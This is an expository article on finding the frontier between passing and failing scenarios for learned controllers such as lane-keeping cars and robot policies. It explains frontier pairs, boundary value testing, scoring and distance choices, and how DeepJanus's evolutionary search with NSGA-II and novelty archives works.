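# Mapping the frontier between passing and failing behaviour of learned controllers

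## What the frontier of a controller's behaviour is

A learned controller, or policy, is a program that turns observations into actions. It learns to do this from data or through reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), rather than following rules written by an engineer. Examples include driving networks and the networks that steer many robot arms. Every learned controller handles some situations and fails in others, and the border between the two is the frontier of its behaviour. Knowing where that frontier lies helps a tester judge where to trust the controller.

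The easiest example to think about is a lane-keeping car, which Riccio and Tonella trained in a driving simulator for *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020). A neural network receives the image from the car's camera and returns a steering angle. It learned from images labelled with the steering angles of the simulator's autopilot, which works from the exact geometry of the road. The car has to stay in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. Every test has the same green grass and clear daytime weather, and only the shape of the road changes.

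Much of the current work concerns robots. Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into low-level movements. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models (OpenVLA, π0, GR00T-N1.6 and EO-1) on one simulated task, picking up an object such as a carrot or a sponge. The vocabulary below applies to both the robot arm and the car.

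### Scenarios, passes and failures

A scenario is one complete test situation, specified by a list of numbers called its scenario parameters. The list is long for a full driving simulator. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) includes the time of day, the weather, the map, the car's start point, destination and target speed, the number of pedestrians, and the number and positions of other vehicles. Kanwal and colleagues need only the object, its position and its orientation. The tester chooses what to vary. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), the track stays the same, and a scenario is the state in which the car starts on it.

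The scenario space is the set of all combinations that the tester allows. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) gives a clean definition. Each continuous parameter $p_i$ (a speed, say) lies in a range $[\underline{p}_i, \overline{p}_i]$, and each discrete parameter $q_j$ (a weather preset) comes from a finite set $Q_j$. The volume of the space is then

$$V = \prod_i (\overline{p}_i - \underline{p}_i)\cdot\prod_j |Q_j|.$$

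Every new parameter multiplies the volume by its own range, which is why nobody tests a realistic scenario space point by point.

Finding a frontier also requires deciding what counts as a pass. Riccio and Tonella's car fails when it leaves its lane, and Kanwal and colleagues' robot passes when it has grasped and lifted the object. The choice is sometimes awkward. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) gives an example in which a car has to drive between two vehicles parked on opposite shoulders. Neither sticks out into the road, so the car should go straight through. The experimenters narrowed the gap step by step, repeated the run at each width, and found a clear point at which the driving agent no longer attempted it. That point is a frontier in a space with one parameter, the width of the gap. But an agent that stops short hits nothing and doesn't finish its route, so whether the run passes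 depends on the scoring rule.

A robot policy can succeed in a scene on one attempt and fail in the same scene on the next. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each scene a success rate over repeated runs. It looks for pairs of nearby scenes, slightly different in position, orientation or size, between which the rate drops. The success rate falls steeply across this border, but less abruptly than the lane-keeping car goes from passing to failing.

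### A plot with two parameters

A car's lane-keeping scenarios can be plotted with the curvature of the bend along the bottom and the car's speed up the side, so that each point is one scenario. Curvature is one divided by the radius, so a bend with a radius of 50 metres has a curvature of 0.02 per metre. The sideways acceleration needed to follow the bend is the speed squared times the curvature. If, for illustration, the car holds its lane whenever this is below 4 m/s², passes fill the lower left of the plot, failures fill the upper right, and a falling curve separates them.

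A learned controller could easily also have a small pocket of failures that physics does not explain, among gentle bends with radii near 200 metres taken at speeds near 15 m/s, perhaps because the training images included few such bends.

The plot needs one more line to mark the edge of the validity domain, the set of scenarios that the controller is required to handle. This set does not depend on the controller. For roads, Riccio and Tonella took their limit from the American highway design guidelines, which recommend a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour, or about 3.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The guidelines set a minimum radius for each speed, but a flat limit of 3 m/s² will do for the toy.

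| Scenario | Speed (m/s) | Radius (m) | Curvature (1/m) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Result | In the validity domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bend | 10 | 100 | 0.010 | 1.0 | pass | yes |
| Hairpin at motorway speed | 25 | 20 | 0.050 | 31 | fail | no |
| Tight bend, just held | 10 | 26 | 0.038 | 3.8 | pass | no |
| Tight bend, just lost | 10 | 24 | 0.042 | 4.2 | fail | no |
| Gentle bend beside the pocket | 15 | 215 | 0.0047 | 1.0 | pass | yes |
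| Gentle bend in the pocket | 15 | 200 | 0.0050 | 1.1 | fail | yes |

A failure region is a connected set of scenarios on which the controller fails. This plot has two, the large one in the upper right and the pocket. The frontier is the border of both regions, so it consists of the long falling curve and a small closed loop. A frontier pair is two very similar scenarios on opposite sides of the frontier, such as the 26-metre and 24-metre bends at 10 m/s. An isolated failure is a failing scenario that a tester reports without knowing how the controller does on nearby scenarios.

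The plot also shows why testing one parameter at a time is not enough. The toy car can drive at 20 m/s on a straight road and take a 26-metre bend at 10 m/s, but it cannot take that bend at 20 m/s. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes corner cases in the same way, as combinations that make the system fail even though each parameter alone is within the system's capability.

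Kanwal and colleagues describe the failures of robot policies as sparse and clustered, and there is decent evidence that failures do cluster into regions like this. When they let a simple model, trained on the outcomes of earlier scenes, choose which scene to try next, the share of failing scenes for GR00T-N1.6 rose from about 36% under random choice to 65%. Such a rise would be very unlikely if failures had no pattern in the scene parameters. "Sparse" fits their numbers less well, since more than a third of random scenes failed for every policy they tested. For OpenVLA the figure was 95%, so its frontier must run around a few small regions where the policy succeeds.

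### What a pair adds to a lone failure

A car that takes the hairpin at motorway speed fails, but the tester learns almost nothing from the failure. The turn requires a lateral acceleration of 31 m/s², more than three times gravity, and no ordinary car would hold the road. A search that rewards only failure will collect hundreds of cases like this.

The tester learns more from the 26-metre and 24-metre bends. The two runs differ only by two metres of radius at the same speed, so the tester knows what changed the outcome. And because the failing scenario is so close to one the car managed, it cannot be absurdly hard. Riccio and Tonella base their case for pairs on this second reason. They argue that a failure close to something the system does well is likely to be a valid corner case, whereas a search for single failures tends to produce uninteresting ones far from the frontier.

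The argument is good but has a gap, because being close to something the car *can* do doesn't mean being close to something it *ought* to do. Both sides of the tight-bend pair lie outside the toy's validity domain because the car does better than the rule requires, so that pair would not worry an engineer. The pair at 215 and 200 metres is alarming, and only the validity rule distinguishes the two pairs.

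### Boundary values in ordinary software

Testing in close pairs comes from ordinary software testing. Testers have long assumed that a program sorts its inputs into groups and treats all members of a group alike, so a few tests per group are enough. Programmers make mistakes most often at the edges of these groups, typically by being off by one, so boundary value testing puts tests on both sides of an edge. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021) gives the textbook example of the day of the month, for which a tester tries 0 and 1 at one end and values from 28 to 32 at the other.

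Glenford Myers described the method informally in 1979, and White and Cohen treated it more formally a year later. According to *Automated black-box boundary value detection*, the evidence for it was mixed at first. A 1990 study found random testing at least as effective, but later studies, including one in 1997 on a real software project, found boundary tests better at exposing faults. The method's lasting weakness was that nobody had a general definition of a boundary, and Myers thought finding one took some creativity.

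One definition, which Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, credit to Robert Hierons, already has the shape of a frontier pair: two inputs that lie close together and belong to adjacent groups. It still presupposes that the tester knows the groups. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, got rid of that requirement by borrowing from calculus. A derivative measures how much a function's output changes for a small change in its input. For a program $P$ and two inputs $a$ and $b$, they divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs:

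$$\mathrm{PDQ}(a,b) = \frac{d_o(P(a),P(b))}{d_i(a,b)}.$$

A high value marks a pair that straddles a boundary. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, call the property "boundariness".

*Automated black-box boundary value detection* applies the formula to a small function that turns a number of bytes into readable text. The function returns "99.9 kB" for 99949 and "100.0 kB" for 99950. With the difference in text length as the output distance, the outputs are 1 apart and so are the inputs, which gives a quotient of 1. Replacing 99950 with 99951 lowers the quotient to 0.5, because the pair still crosses the same boundary but the inputs are now 2 apart. For 99948 and 99949, which both give "99.9 kB", the quotient is 0.

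The formula also applies to controllers, and it becomes simpler if the only output that matters is pass or fail. The output distance is then 1 for a pair that straddles the frontier and 0 for any other pair. The quotient for a frontier pair is one divided by the distance between the two scenarios, so the best pair is the one whose scenarios are closest together. DeepJanus, Riccio and Tonella's search tool, also selects the closer pair when two pairs are similar.

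However, both "99.9 kB" and "100.0 kB" are correct answers, so the edge between them is not a fault. An edge in ordinary software is a fault when it is in the wrong place. Dobslaw and colleagues therefore distinguish the expected boundaries, which follow from the program's purpose, from the actual boundaries of the code, and they define boundary value testing as checking that the two coincide. They found a mismatch in the date library of the programming language Julia. The library declares a latest possible date, about 252 trillion years from now, but it handles the following day correctly. Further out, it accepts the 31st of a month and returns the 28th.

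### The frontier of a neural network

With the date library, a tester can find the line of code that compares the day with a limit. A lane-keeping network has no such line. It computes a steering angle from the pixels of an image, and although a tester can read the weights it uses, the radius of a bend does not appear among them. The network also returns an angle for any image, including images of roads that nobody could drive. One wrong angle is not in itself a failure, because the car leaves its lane after a series of decisions, each of which changes the next image.

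Riccio and Tonella explain the difficulty using ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving under which manufacturers should identify unsafe situations and demonstrate that they are sufficiently implausible. Engineers usually do this by breaking a system's behaviour down into logical conditions. The behaviour of a neural network "cannot be decomposed via logical conditions", so its frontier has to be found by running the system.

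Riccio and Tonella's 2020 definition is much like Hierons's, without the groups. They define the frontier of behaviours as a set of pairs of similar inputs, where one input in each pair triggers the expected behaviour and the other does not. In their study of handwritten digits, a frontier pair might be a "5" that the network classifies correctly and a slightly bent copy that it misclassifies. It helps to keep the word "frontier" for the border itself and treat each pair as a sample of it. Driving research already had the idea of a border in scenario space, as the performance boundary of 2019 shows, and Feldt and Dobslaw had already proposed searching for pairs of inputs. Riccio and Tonella combined the two ideas and added the requirement that one input in each pair pass and the other fail.

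Testers judge the system by comparing its frontier with the validity domain. If the frontier lies wholly outside the domain, the system passes the quality check, and any part of the frontier that falls inside is a defect. A poorly trained digit classifier misreads fives that anyone can recognise, while a good one starts to fail on shapes such as a five whose top has closed into a circle, making it look like a nine. Unlike boundary value testing, this check does not penalise a system for handling inputs outside the validity domain. A date library is faulty if it accepts invalid dates, but a car is not faulty for being able to drive bends sharper than those on any legal road.

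If no part of the frontier lies inside the validity domain and the car passes at least one valid scenario, it passes them all. If it passed one valid scenario and failed another, any continuous path between them within the domain would contain a point where the outcome flips, and the frontier would be inside the domain at that point. This argument requires the domain to be in one piece. A discrete parameter such as a weather preset splits the domain into slices, and each slice then needs its own passing scenario.

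It also needs the whole frontier, but a search returns only a sample. A tester who found forty pairs along the falling curve of the toy plot but missed the loop around the pocket would see that all forty lie outside the validity domain and would approve the car.

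## Choosing scenarios, a distance and a pass/fail score

Before the search begins, the tester chooses which parameters describe a scenario, how to score a run, and how to measure the distance between two scenarios. These choices partly determine whether the search finds a small pocket of failures like the toy car's. A bad choice rarely stops the search from running, but it distorts the results. For instance, the search may report failures that are not really failures, or frontier pairs that depend more on the tester's units than on the controller.

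### Scenario parameters

If a system takes images, a tester can vary the pixels. The tool DLFuzz starts from an image that a network classifies correctly and changes pixel values slightly until the network gets it wrong. The tester doesn't need to describe what the image shows, and small changes usually don't alter its content. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to label images from five test generators. For handwritten digits, the participants recognised every DLFuzz image as a digit, and in 99% of cases it was still the original digit.

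Varying single images is the wrong way to test a controller, though, because one wrong steering angle is not yet a failure. DLFuzz alters one stored image at a time, so Riccio and Tonella could not use it on their driving network in 2020. Even on digits, it did not distinguish a good classifier from a poor one, because the images it produced were about as far from a clean reference digit for a classifier with 84% accuracy as for one with 99%.

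DeepJanus instead varies a model of the input, which is a short list of numbers from which a program draws the image or the road. For a digit, a tracing program converts the strokes into Bézier curves, smooth curves with two end points and two control points that pull the line towards them. DeepJanus moves one of these points and redraws the digit, and after a small change the strokes still look like pen strokes. For a road, the numbers are the positions of control points along the centre line, which the program joins with Catmull-Rom splines, smooth curves that pass through the points. Each starting road had ten control points 25 metres apart, so about twenty numbers describe a whole road.

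This works only as well as the model does. The 2022 comparison also included photographs of house numbers. Every image in the table below began as a "5", and the network under test had misclassified it.

| Test generator | Handwritten digits: people recognised a digit | ...and it was still a 5 | House numbers: people recognised a digit | ...and it was still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz (pixels) | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
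| DeepJanus (vector curves) | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

The vector model reduces a colour photograph to a black-and-white outline, which suits ink on paper but not photographs of house numbers. In the last column, more than nine in ten of the house numbers that people could read were no longer fives, so the network had not necessarily made a mistake. A tester who trusted the tool's list of failures would have blamed the network for problems caused by the poor vector model. Riccio and Tonella found no workable model for everyday photographs.

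Roads are much easier to model, but the same road can be described in several ways. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses the angle and length of each segment, and *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses a series of curvature values. The choice matters when a search changes one number at a time. In a Catmull-Rom road, each piece depends on only four neighbouring control points (*Two is Better Than One*, 2023), so moving one point bends the road locally. Changing the first curvature value swings the whole of the remaining road round. Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa build the road from a Bézier curve in *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021), where each control point also affects the entire shape. Local changes suit frontier pairs better, because the tester can identify the bend that made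 the car fail.

Testers of complete driving systems and robots usually vary the simulator's settings. These settings are easy to interpret, and the simulator can render nearly any combination of them, but testers can vary only what the simulator exposes. For example, the robot scenes of Kanwal and colleagues use seven objects and a 0.45 by 0.4 unit area of a table.

The remaining option is to fix the surroundings and vary the starting state. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed entry port. The controller is conventional, but the problem of choosing parameters is the same. The paper describes the starting state by two angles and an insertion depth, rather than by the robot's five motor positions or the needle tip's location, because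 every combination of the angles and depth describes a needle that points through the port.

### Constraints that keep a scenario valid

Many lists of numbers describe scenarios that are not worth simulating. For example, random control points easily produce a road that crosses itself, which makes it unclear which lane the car should keep at the crossing. Riccio and Tonella therefore require that a road not cross itself, fit inside a square of fixed size, and start and end at different places. When a change breaks one of these rules, DeepJanus tries other changes until one satisfies them all.

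A yearly competition for tools that test lane-keeping cars has similar rules. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* describes the 2023 edition, in which a road had to fit on a map of 200 by 200 units without crossing itself or turning too sharply. The generator in that paper draws random roads until it gets a valid one. This is sensible when a check takes almost no time and a simulation takes 30 to 40 seconds, but it gets harder when valid scenarios are rare. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024) mentions an earlier generator that built roads from curvature and had difficulty producing valid ones.

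Jiang and colleagues found that the robot could realise only 4.79% of randomly drawn positions for the needle's tip. The share was 24.51% with a statistical compression of the motor positions, and 100% with their angles and depth, which were restricted beforehand to combinations the robot can reach. The difference in computing time was smaller than these percentages suggest, because the rejected candidates never reached the simulator. Producing 18,412 valid starts took about 12 seconds by tip position and 2 seconds by angles and depth.

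The choice of parameters also affects which scenarios come up often, and this may change which failures the tests find. Random tests by tip position produced 943 failures, all of one kind, in which the needle went straight from inside the eye into forbidden tissue. Random tests by angles and depth produced 624 failures of six kinds, including some in which the needle left safely through the port and then hit the tissue from outside. Only 15 of the 624 were of the rarer kinds, so the evidence isn't overwhelming, but the difference has a plausible explanation. The possible needle directions fan out from the port, so most possible tip positions lie deep in the eye, and uniform draws of tip position rarely start the needle near the port.

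Testers also have to decide which roads to exclude from the search. The competition rules out very sharp turns. DeepJanus has no such rule, so it can search roads outside the validity domain, and the tester compares the frontier with that domain afterwards. If Riccio and Tonella had limited the search to roads that meet the design guidelines, they could not have seen how far beyond the guidelines a good car keeps its lane. A tester who only wants a list of defects would do better to make the guidelines a constraint and avoid simulating roads that violate them.

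### The signed score

A frontier search needs to know more than whether the car passed. Take a lane of width $w$, and let $d(t)$ be the distance of the car from the lane's centre at time $t$. The edge is $w/2$ from the centre, so the room the car has left is $w/2 - d(t)$, which is negative when the car is out of its lane. One departure is enough to fail the run, so the run passes only if the car has room left at every moment. It is therefore enough to look at the worst moment:

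$$s = \min_t\left(\frac{w}{2} - d(t)\right) = \frac{w}{2} - \max_t d(t).$$

DeepJanus scores the driving network by half the lane width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that drifts at most 1.6 metres scores $2 - 1.6 = +0.4$, and one that drifts 2.3 metres scores $2 - 2.3 = -0.3$. For the digit classifier, the score is the network's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any wrong digit, which also changes sign exactly where the answer switches between right and wrong.

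The lane score treats the car as a point at its centre of mass. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and runs parallel to the lane, a drift of 1.6 metres puts half a metre of it over the line, about 28% of its area. At 2.3 metres, about 67% is outside. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) uses the same formula to guide its search, but under competition rules that fail a run only when the share of the car's area outside the lane exceeds a tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, the run with the 1.6-metre drift fails despite scoring +0.4. With a tolerance of 80%, the run with the 2.3-metre drift passes despite scoring -0.3. The formula still ranks the runs sensibly, but zero no longer marks the frontier, so a search for sign changes would return pairs away from it.

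The alternative to a score is a flag, which records only pass or fail. Suppose the car drifts 0.5, 1.2 and 1.9 metres on three roads. The scores are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.1, and a search can use the downward trend to keep pushing the car towards the edge. With a flag, all three runs are passes, so the search has no information about which changes bring the car closer to failing. Software testers had the same problem with programs that branch on yes/no variables. According to *FlagRemover* (2011), flags create plateaux on which a guided search becomes no better than random testing.

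For collisions, the usual substitute for a pass/fail flag is the shortest distance between the car and an obstacle during the run, which *scenoRITA* (2021) uses. This distance varies among passes but is zero for every collision, so it can't guide a search among the failures. That is fine for someone who only wants to cause a crash, but a frontier search also has to move from failures back towards passes. The tester would therefore need to extend the score below zero, for example with minus the speed at impact.

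The minimum over a run also throws information away. *SimADFuzz* (2024) gives an example in which one vehicle brakes and keeps 5 metres from another, and a little later two vehicles come within 7 metres of each other. The minimum is 5 whatever happens at the later moment, so a search gets no credit for making that moment more dangerous. One remedy is to add an average. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) gives each conflict between vehicles a conflict time, where a shorter time means that a collision is more likely, and scores a scenario as

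$$F = (L - \bar{c}) + (L - c_{\min}),$$

where $L$ is the longest conflict time that counts, $\bar{c}$ is the average conflict time in the scenario, and $c_{\min}$ is the shortest. With a limit of 3 seconds and conflicts of 2 seconds and 1 second, the average term is 1.5 and the worst-case term is 2, so $F = 3.5$. Halving the 2-second conflict raises $F$ to 4, whereas a pure minimum would not move. But no value of $F$ marks the point where a collision starts. It is a better guide towards danger than the minimum and a worse definition of the frontier.

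### Tasks without a natural score

Driving is easier to score on a continuous scale than grasping, because the lane has a width and obstacles have positions. Kanwal and colleagues record only 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one. Scoring a grasp by how high the robot lifts the object would leave many different failures tied at zero. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) sorts failed runs into kinds, including an unstable grip, a loop of repeated movements, and a "state mismatch", in which the robot carries on from a wrong assumption about how much of the task is done. It is hard to say which of these is nearest to success. A complete failure could also score well on height. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), a run succeeds only if the robot ends up holding the object named in the instruction, so a robot that lifts the wrong one has failed however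 high it lifts it.

Even a pass/fail result can be wrong. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) found runs that an automatic check had marked as successes although the robot had not achieved them, for example because the object was already in its target when the run began. Such errors would create false frontier pairs wherever a wrongly passed scene lies next to a failed one.

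A tester can also learn the score from examples. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 recordings of real robots and trained models to grade how well a robot carried out its task. The best models' rankings correlate at 0.81 to 0.84 with the annotated rankings, which is good enough to guide a search. These models also detect success correctly about 91% of the time, so using them to decide pass or fail would misclassify about one run in eleven. The error rate is probably higher for runs that narrowly pass or fail, which are the ones that matter for mapping the frontier.

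Kanwal and colleagues get round the problem by training a model on earlier outcomes to predict the probability that a new scene will fail. They can train it as soon as they have seen one success and one failure. Each outcome is still 0 or 1, but the predicted probability varies across the table, which gives the search a slope to follow. That slope is only as reliable as a prediction from at most 200 runs. Zhang and colleagues instead repeat each scene and use its success rate, which gives a graded number without a prediction but takes many more runs.

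### Distance between scenarios

To find frontier pairs, the tester also needs a way to measure how similar two inputs are. For images, Riccio and Tonella use the Euclidean distance between pixels, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences in brightness between corresponding pixels. It's simple and works for any two images of equal size, but it compares positions rather than shapes. For example, with brightness running from 0 to 1, if a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide shifts right by one pixel, 40 pixels change and the distance is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$, though nobody would notice. Filling in five pixels to close the gap in the top of a "5", so that it reads as a "9", gives a distance of only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$.

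Roads have the same problem, because a bend that comes a little earlier is still the same bend. For roads, Riccio and Tonella use a weighted Levenshtein distance. The ordinary Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The weighted version gives different edits different costs, and here it compares the points and angles along the centre lines. Describe a road, for illustration, by how many degrees it turns in each of five pieces:

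- Road A: 0, 10, 20, 30, 0
- Road B: 10, 20, 30, 0, 0 (the same bend, one piece earlier)
- Road C: 0, 10, 20, 45, 0 (a sharper bend)

The Euclidean distance from A to B is about 35 and from A to C it is 15, so C, the sharper road, counts as closer to A. Suppose we instead use an edit distance, where substituting a piece adds one per degree of change, and inserting or deleting a piece adds its angle plus one. Turning A into B then means deleting the straight piece at the front and adding one at the end, for a total of 2, while turning A into C still gives 15. The edit distance better reflects how similar the roads are to drive, at least if it doesn't matter how far along the road the bend comes.

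When a scenario is a short list of settings and distance is Euclidean, the choice of units determines which pairs are close. The toy car passes on a bend with a 26-metre radius at 10 m/s. It fails if the radius shrinks to 24 metres. It also fails if the speed rises to 11 m/s instead, since the sideways acceleration is then 4.7 m/s². Either failure could form a pair with the pass. The table shows the distance from the pass to each failure.

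| How the tester measures | Tighter bend (24 m) | Faster car (11 m/s) | Closer failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius in metres, speed in m/s | 2 | 1 | faster car |
| Radius in metres, speed in km/h | 2 | 3.6 | tighter bend |
| Radius and speed as shares of their ranges | 0.004 | 0.033 | tighter bend |
| Curvature and speed as shares of their ranges | 0.033 | 0.033 | tie |

The last two rows assume speeds from 0 to 30 m/s and radii from 10 to 500 metres. Dividing each parameter by its range is the standard remedy and removes the units, but the distance still depends on the range the tester chose and on whether the tester used radius or curvature. The controller is identical in all four rows. A search that keeps the closest pairs would return mostly pairs that differ in speed under the first measure and mostly pairs that differ in radius under the second, so a tester might wrongly conclude that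 the car is sensitive to one parameter and not the other.

A poor distance may also waste a search. Kanwal and colleagues picked each new scene to be as far as possible from all earlier ones, without any learned model. This raised the share of failures by at most 1.5 percentage points over random picks. Their formula sums unweighted squared differences over all the scene's features. If a program numbered the seven objects from 1 to 7, swapping one object for another would count for more than any move across the table. But spreading tests out may help little anyway when more than a third of random scenes fail, so the distance may not be to blame.

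Distance between motor commands can also be misleading for robot arms. Jiang and colleagues point out that different commands can put the tool in the same position, so two scenarios can be far apart by this measure but identical for the patient.

Riccio and Tonella reused both of their distances from earlier work without tuning them, and they list this choice among the threats to their results. One precaution is to measure the finished pairs again with a second reasonable distance, which needs no new simulations, and to distrust any pair that is close under only one of the two distances.

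## How DeepJanus searches for frontier pairs

DeepJanus uses evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate answers, makes slightly altered copies of them, rates originals and copies with one or more fitness functions, and carries the best into the next generation. Each candidate is a pair of scenarios, rather than the single scenario used in most test generators, and the search tries to turn each pair into a frontier pair.

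In the slides for their 2020 talk, Riccio and Tonella list three goals for these pairs: they should lie close to the frontier, the two members of each pair should be similar, and the pairs should differ from one another. The last goal makes the problem hard because a search that only tries to reach the frontier tends to find a stretch that is easy to reach and stay there.

### Seeds, pairs and mutation

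The search starts from seeds, scenarios that the controller passes. For the lane-keeping car, Riccio and Tonella generated random valid roads and used twelve on which the car stayed in its lane. For the digit classifier, they used 100 images of a "5" that the network classified correctly. They ran the search ten times on each system, with new seeds for every run.

To make a pair, DeepJanus copies a seed twice and mutates one of the copies. For a road, this means moving one control point by a random amount between 1 and 6 units. The mutated road must obey the validity rules and, once drawn, differ from both its parent and the other member of the pair. Checking for a difference matters most for digits, which the program draws on a grid of only 28 by 28 pixels. The smallest mutation to a digit is 0.01, which could easily leave the picture unchanged, and the pair would then consist of two identical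 scenarios.

In later generations, each mutation again changes only one member of a pair, so the two members can become less similar as mutations accumulate.

### Closeness to the frontier

DeepJanus rates each pair with two fitness functions. One of them, $f_2$, measures how close the pair is to the frontier. It multiplies the signed scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the two members, and the search tries to make the result as small as possible:

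$$f_2 = \begin{cases} s_1 \cdot s_2 & \text{if } s_1 \cdot s_2 > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the car passes both roads of a pair with scores of +0.4 and +0.1, whose product is 0.04. A mutation then sharpens a bend in the second road, and the car drifts 0.3 metres too far, so that road's score falls to -0.3. The product is now -0.12, which is not positive, so $f_2$ drops to -1. The pair now straddles the frontier because the car passes one road and fails the other.

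If the search simply minimised the product, it would move away from the frontier in both directions. A pair with scores of +1.5 and -1.5 would get -2.25 and beat a pair with +0.1 and -0.1, which gets -0.01. The fixed value of -1 prevents this by scoring all frontier pairs equally. The drawback is that a road on which the car only just leaves its lane scores no better than one on which it ends up far outside the lane.

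The product can also be misleading when both roads fail, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. If the next mutation takes the passing road from +0.4 to -0.2, the pair's product becomes $(-0.2)\cdot(-0.3) = 0.06$. That is nearly as good as the earlier 0.04, although both roads now fail and so are not a frontier pair.

This does little harm. Every pair starts from a passing seed and changes one member at a time, so it must be a frontier pair before both members can fail, and DeepJanus considers every frontier pair for its archive as soon as it appears. The archive, which holds the results, accepts only pairs with one pass and one failure. A pair with two failures also improves its $f_2$ by moving back towards the frontier, though it may take up a place in the population for a few generations and waste some simulations.

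### Novelty and similarity

The other fitness function, $f_1$, combines the two remaining goals, and the search tries to make it as large as possible:

$$f_1 = \mathrm{spars}(x, A) - k \cdot d(x_1, x_2)$$

Here $x$ is the pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are its members, $d$ is the distance between two scenarios, and $A$ is the archive. The sparseness, $\mathrm{spars}(x, A)$, is the distance from the pair to the nearest pair in the archive. The distance between two pairs is the average distance between their matched members. The members can be matched in two ways, and DeepJanus uses the one that gives the smaller average. For example, if scenarios were points on a line, the pairs (10, 12) and (13, 11) would be 2 apart when matched in order and 1 apart when matched crosswise, so their distance would be 1.

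The sparseness term comes from novelty search, a family of methods that reward candidates for being unlike those already found, not only for progress towards a goal. Riccio and Tonella added it because trial runs without it got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier. The archive records what the search has found. Without one, a population can leave an area and later return to it as if it were new. Novelty search usually rewards differences in behaviour, but DeepJanus measures differences between roads. This is a weaker guarantee of varied failures, because two roads can look very different and still make the car fail at the same kind of bend.

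The constant $k$ sets how much similarity within a pair counts towards $f_1$. Riccio and Tonella regard 1 as a safe value and suggest lowering it when the archive ends up with few pairs. They used 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads. With $k = 0.01$, a pair whose roads are 10 apart loses only 0.1 from its $f_1$, and halving the gap would gain 0.05. Sparseness for roads can reach the tens, so $f_1$ hardly rewards similarity in the driving study. The search relies mostly on small mutations and the archive to keep each pair close. The constant may not have been necessary, because similarity could have been a separate objective. According to *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022), the selection method that DeepJanus uses works well with up to three objectives.

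### Selection in one generation

DeepJanus selects candidates with NSGA-II, a general-purpose algorithm from 2002 for problems with more than one objective. NSGA-II compares candidates by dominance, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ don't need to be weighted against each other. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both functions and better on at least one.

The table shows an invented generation with a population of three pairs, A, C and E, each with one child. Pair A and its child B are the example from above, and $k$ is 0.01.

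| Pair | Scores | Distance between members | Sparseness | $f_1$ (higher is better) | $f_2$ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4, +0.1 | 5 | 50 | 49.95 | 0.04 |
| B, child of A | +0.4, -0.3 | 9 | 48 | 47.91 | -1 |
| C | +1.2, +0.9 | 4 | 60 | 59.96 | 1.08 |
| D, child of C | +1.2, +1.0 | 6 | 55 | 54.94 | 1.20 |
| E | +0.5, +0.9 | 5 | 45 | 44.95 | 0.45 |
| F, child of E | +0.5, +0.2 | 8 | 52 | 51.92 | 0.10 |

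C dominates D because it is better on both functions. A, B and F all dominate E. No pair dominates A, B, C or F, so these four form the first front. D and E form the second. C is far from the frontier, but it survives because it lies in the least explored part of the space.

The population has room for only three of the four pairs, so NSGA-II drops the one with the smallest crowding distance. To compute this distance, it sorts the front by $f_1$, takes the gap between each pair's two neighbours as a share of the whole range, does the same for $f_2$, and adds the two shares. The pairs at the ends, here B and C, get an infinite value and always stay. F gets 0.83 + 0.50 = 1.33 and A gets 0.33 + 0.53 = 0.86, so NSGA-II drops A, which had just produced the only frontier pair in the table.

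DeepJanus uses the same two criteria to pick parents. It draws two pairs and compares their fronts, then their crowding distances if the fronts are equal. The winner has a child, so a good pair can have several children in one generation and a bad one may have none.

Crowding distance compares fitness values rather than the roads themselves, so two pairs of completely different roads count as crowded if their values are close. It matters less as the search goes on, because frontier pairs all have an $f_2$ of -1, and each one therefore dominates any other with a lower $f_1$. Once most of the population has reached the frontier, selection amounts to ranking pairs by $f_1$, which for roads is almost entirely a measure of novelty.

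### The archive

DeepJanus compares each new frontier pair with the nearest pair in its archive. If the distance between the two pairs is above a threshold $t_a$, it adds the new pair. Otherwise, it keeps only the pair whose members are closer together. The search returns the final archive.

In the table above, B has a sparseness of 48. This exceeds the threshold of 35 used for roads, so B enters the archive. Because the archive now contains B, the formula, read literally, gives B a sparseness of zero. The sparseness of all pairs near B also falls, which steers the search elsewhere.

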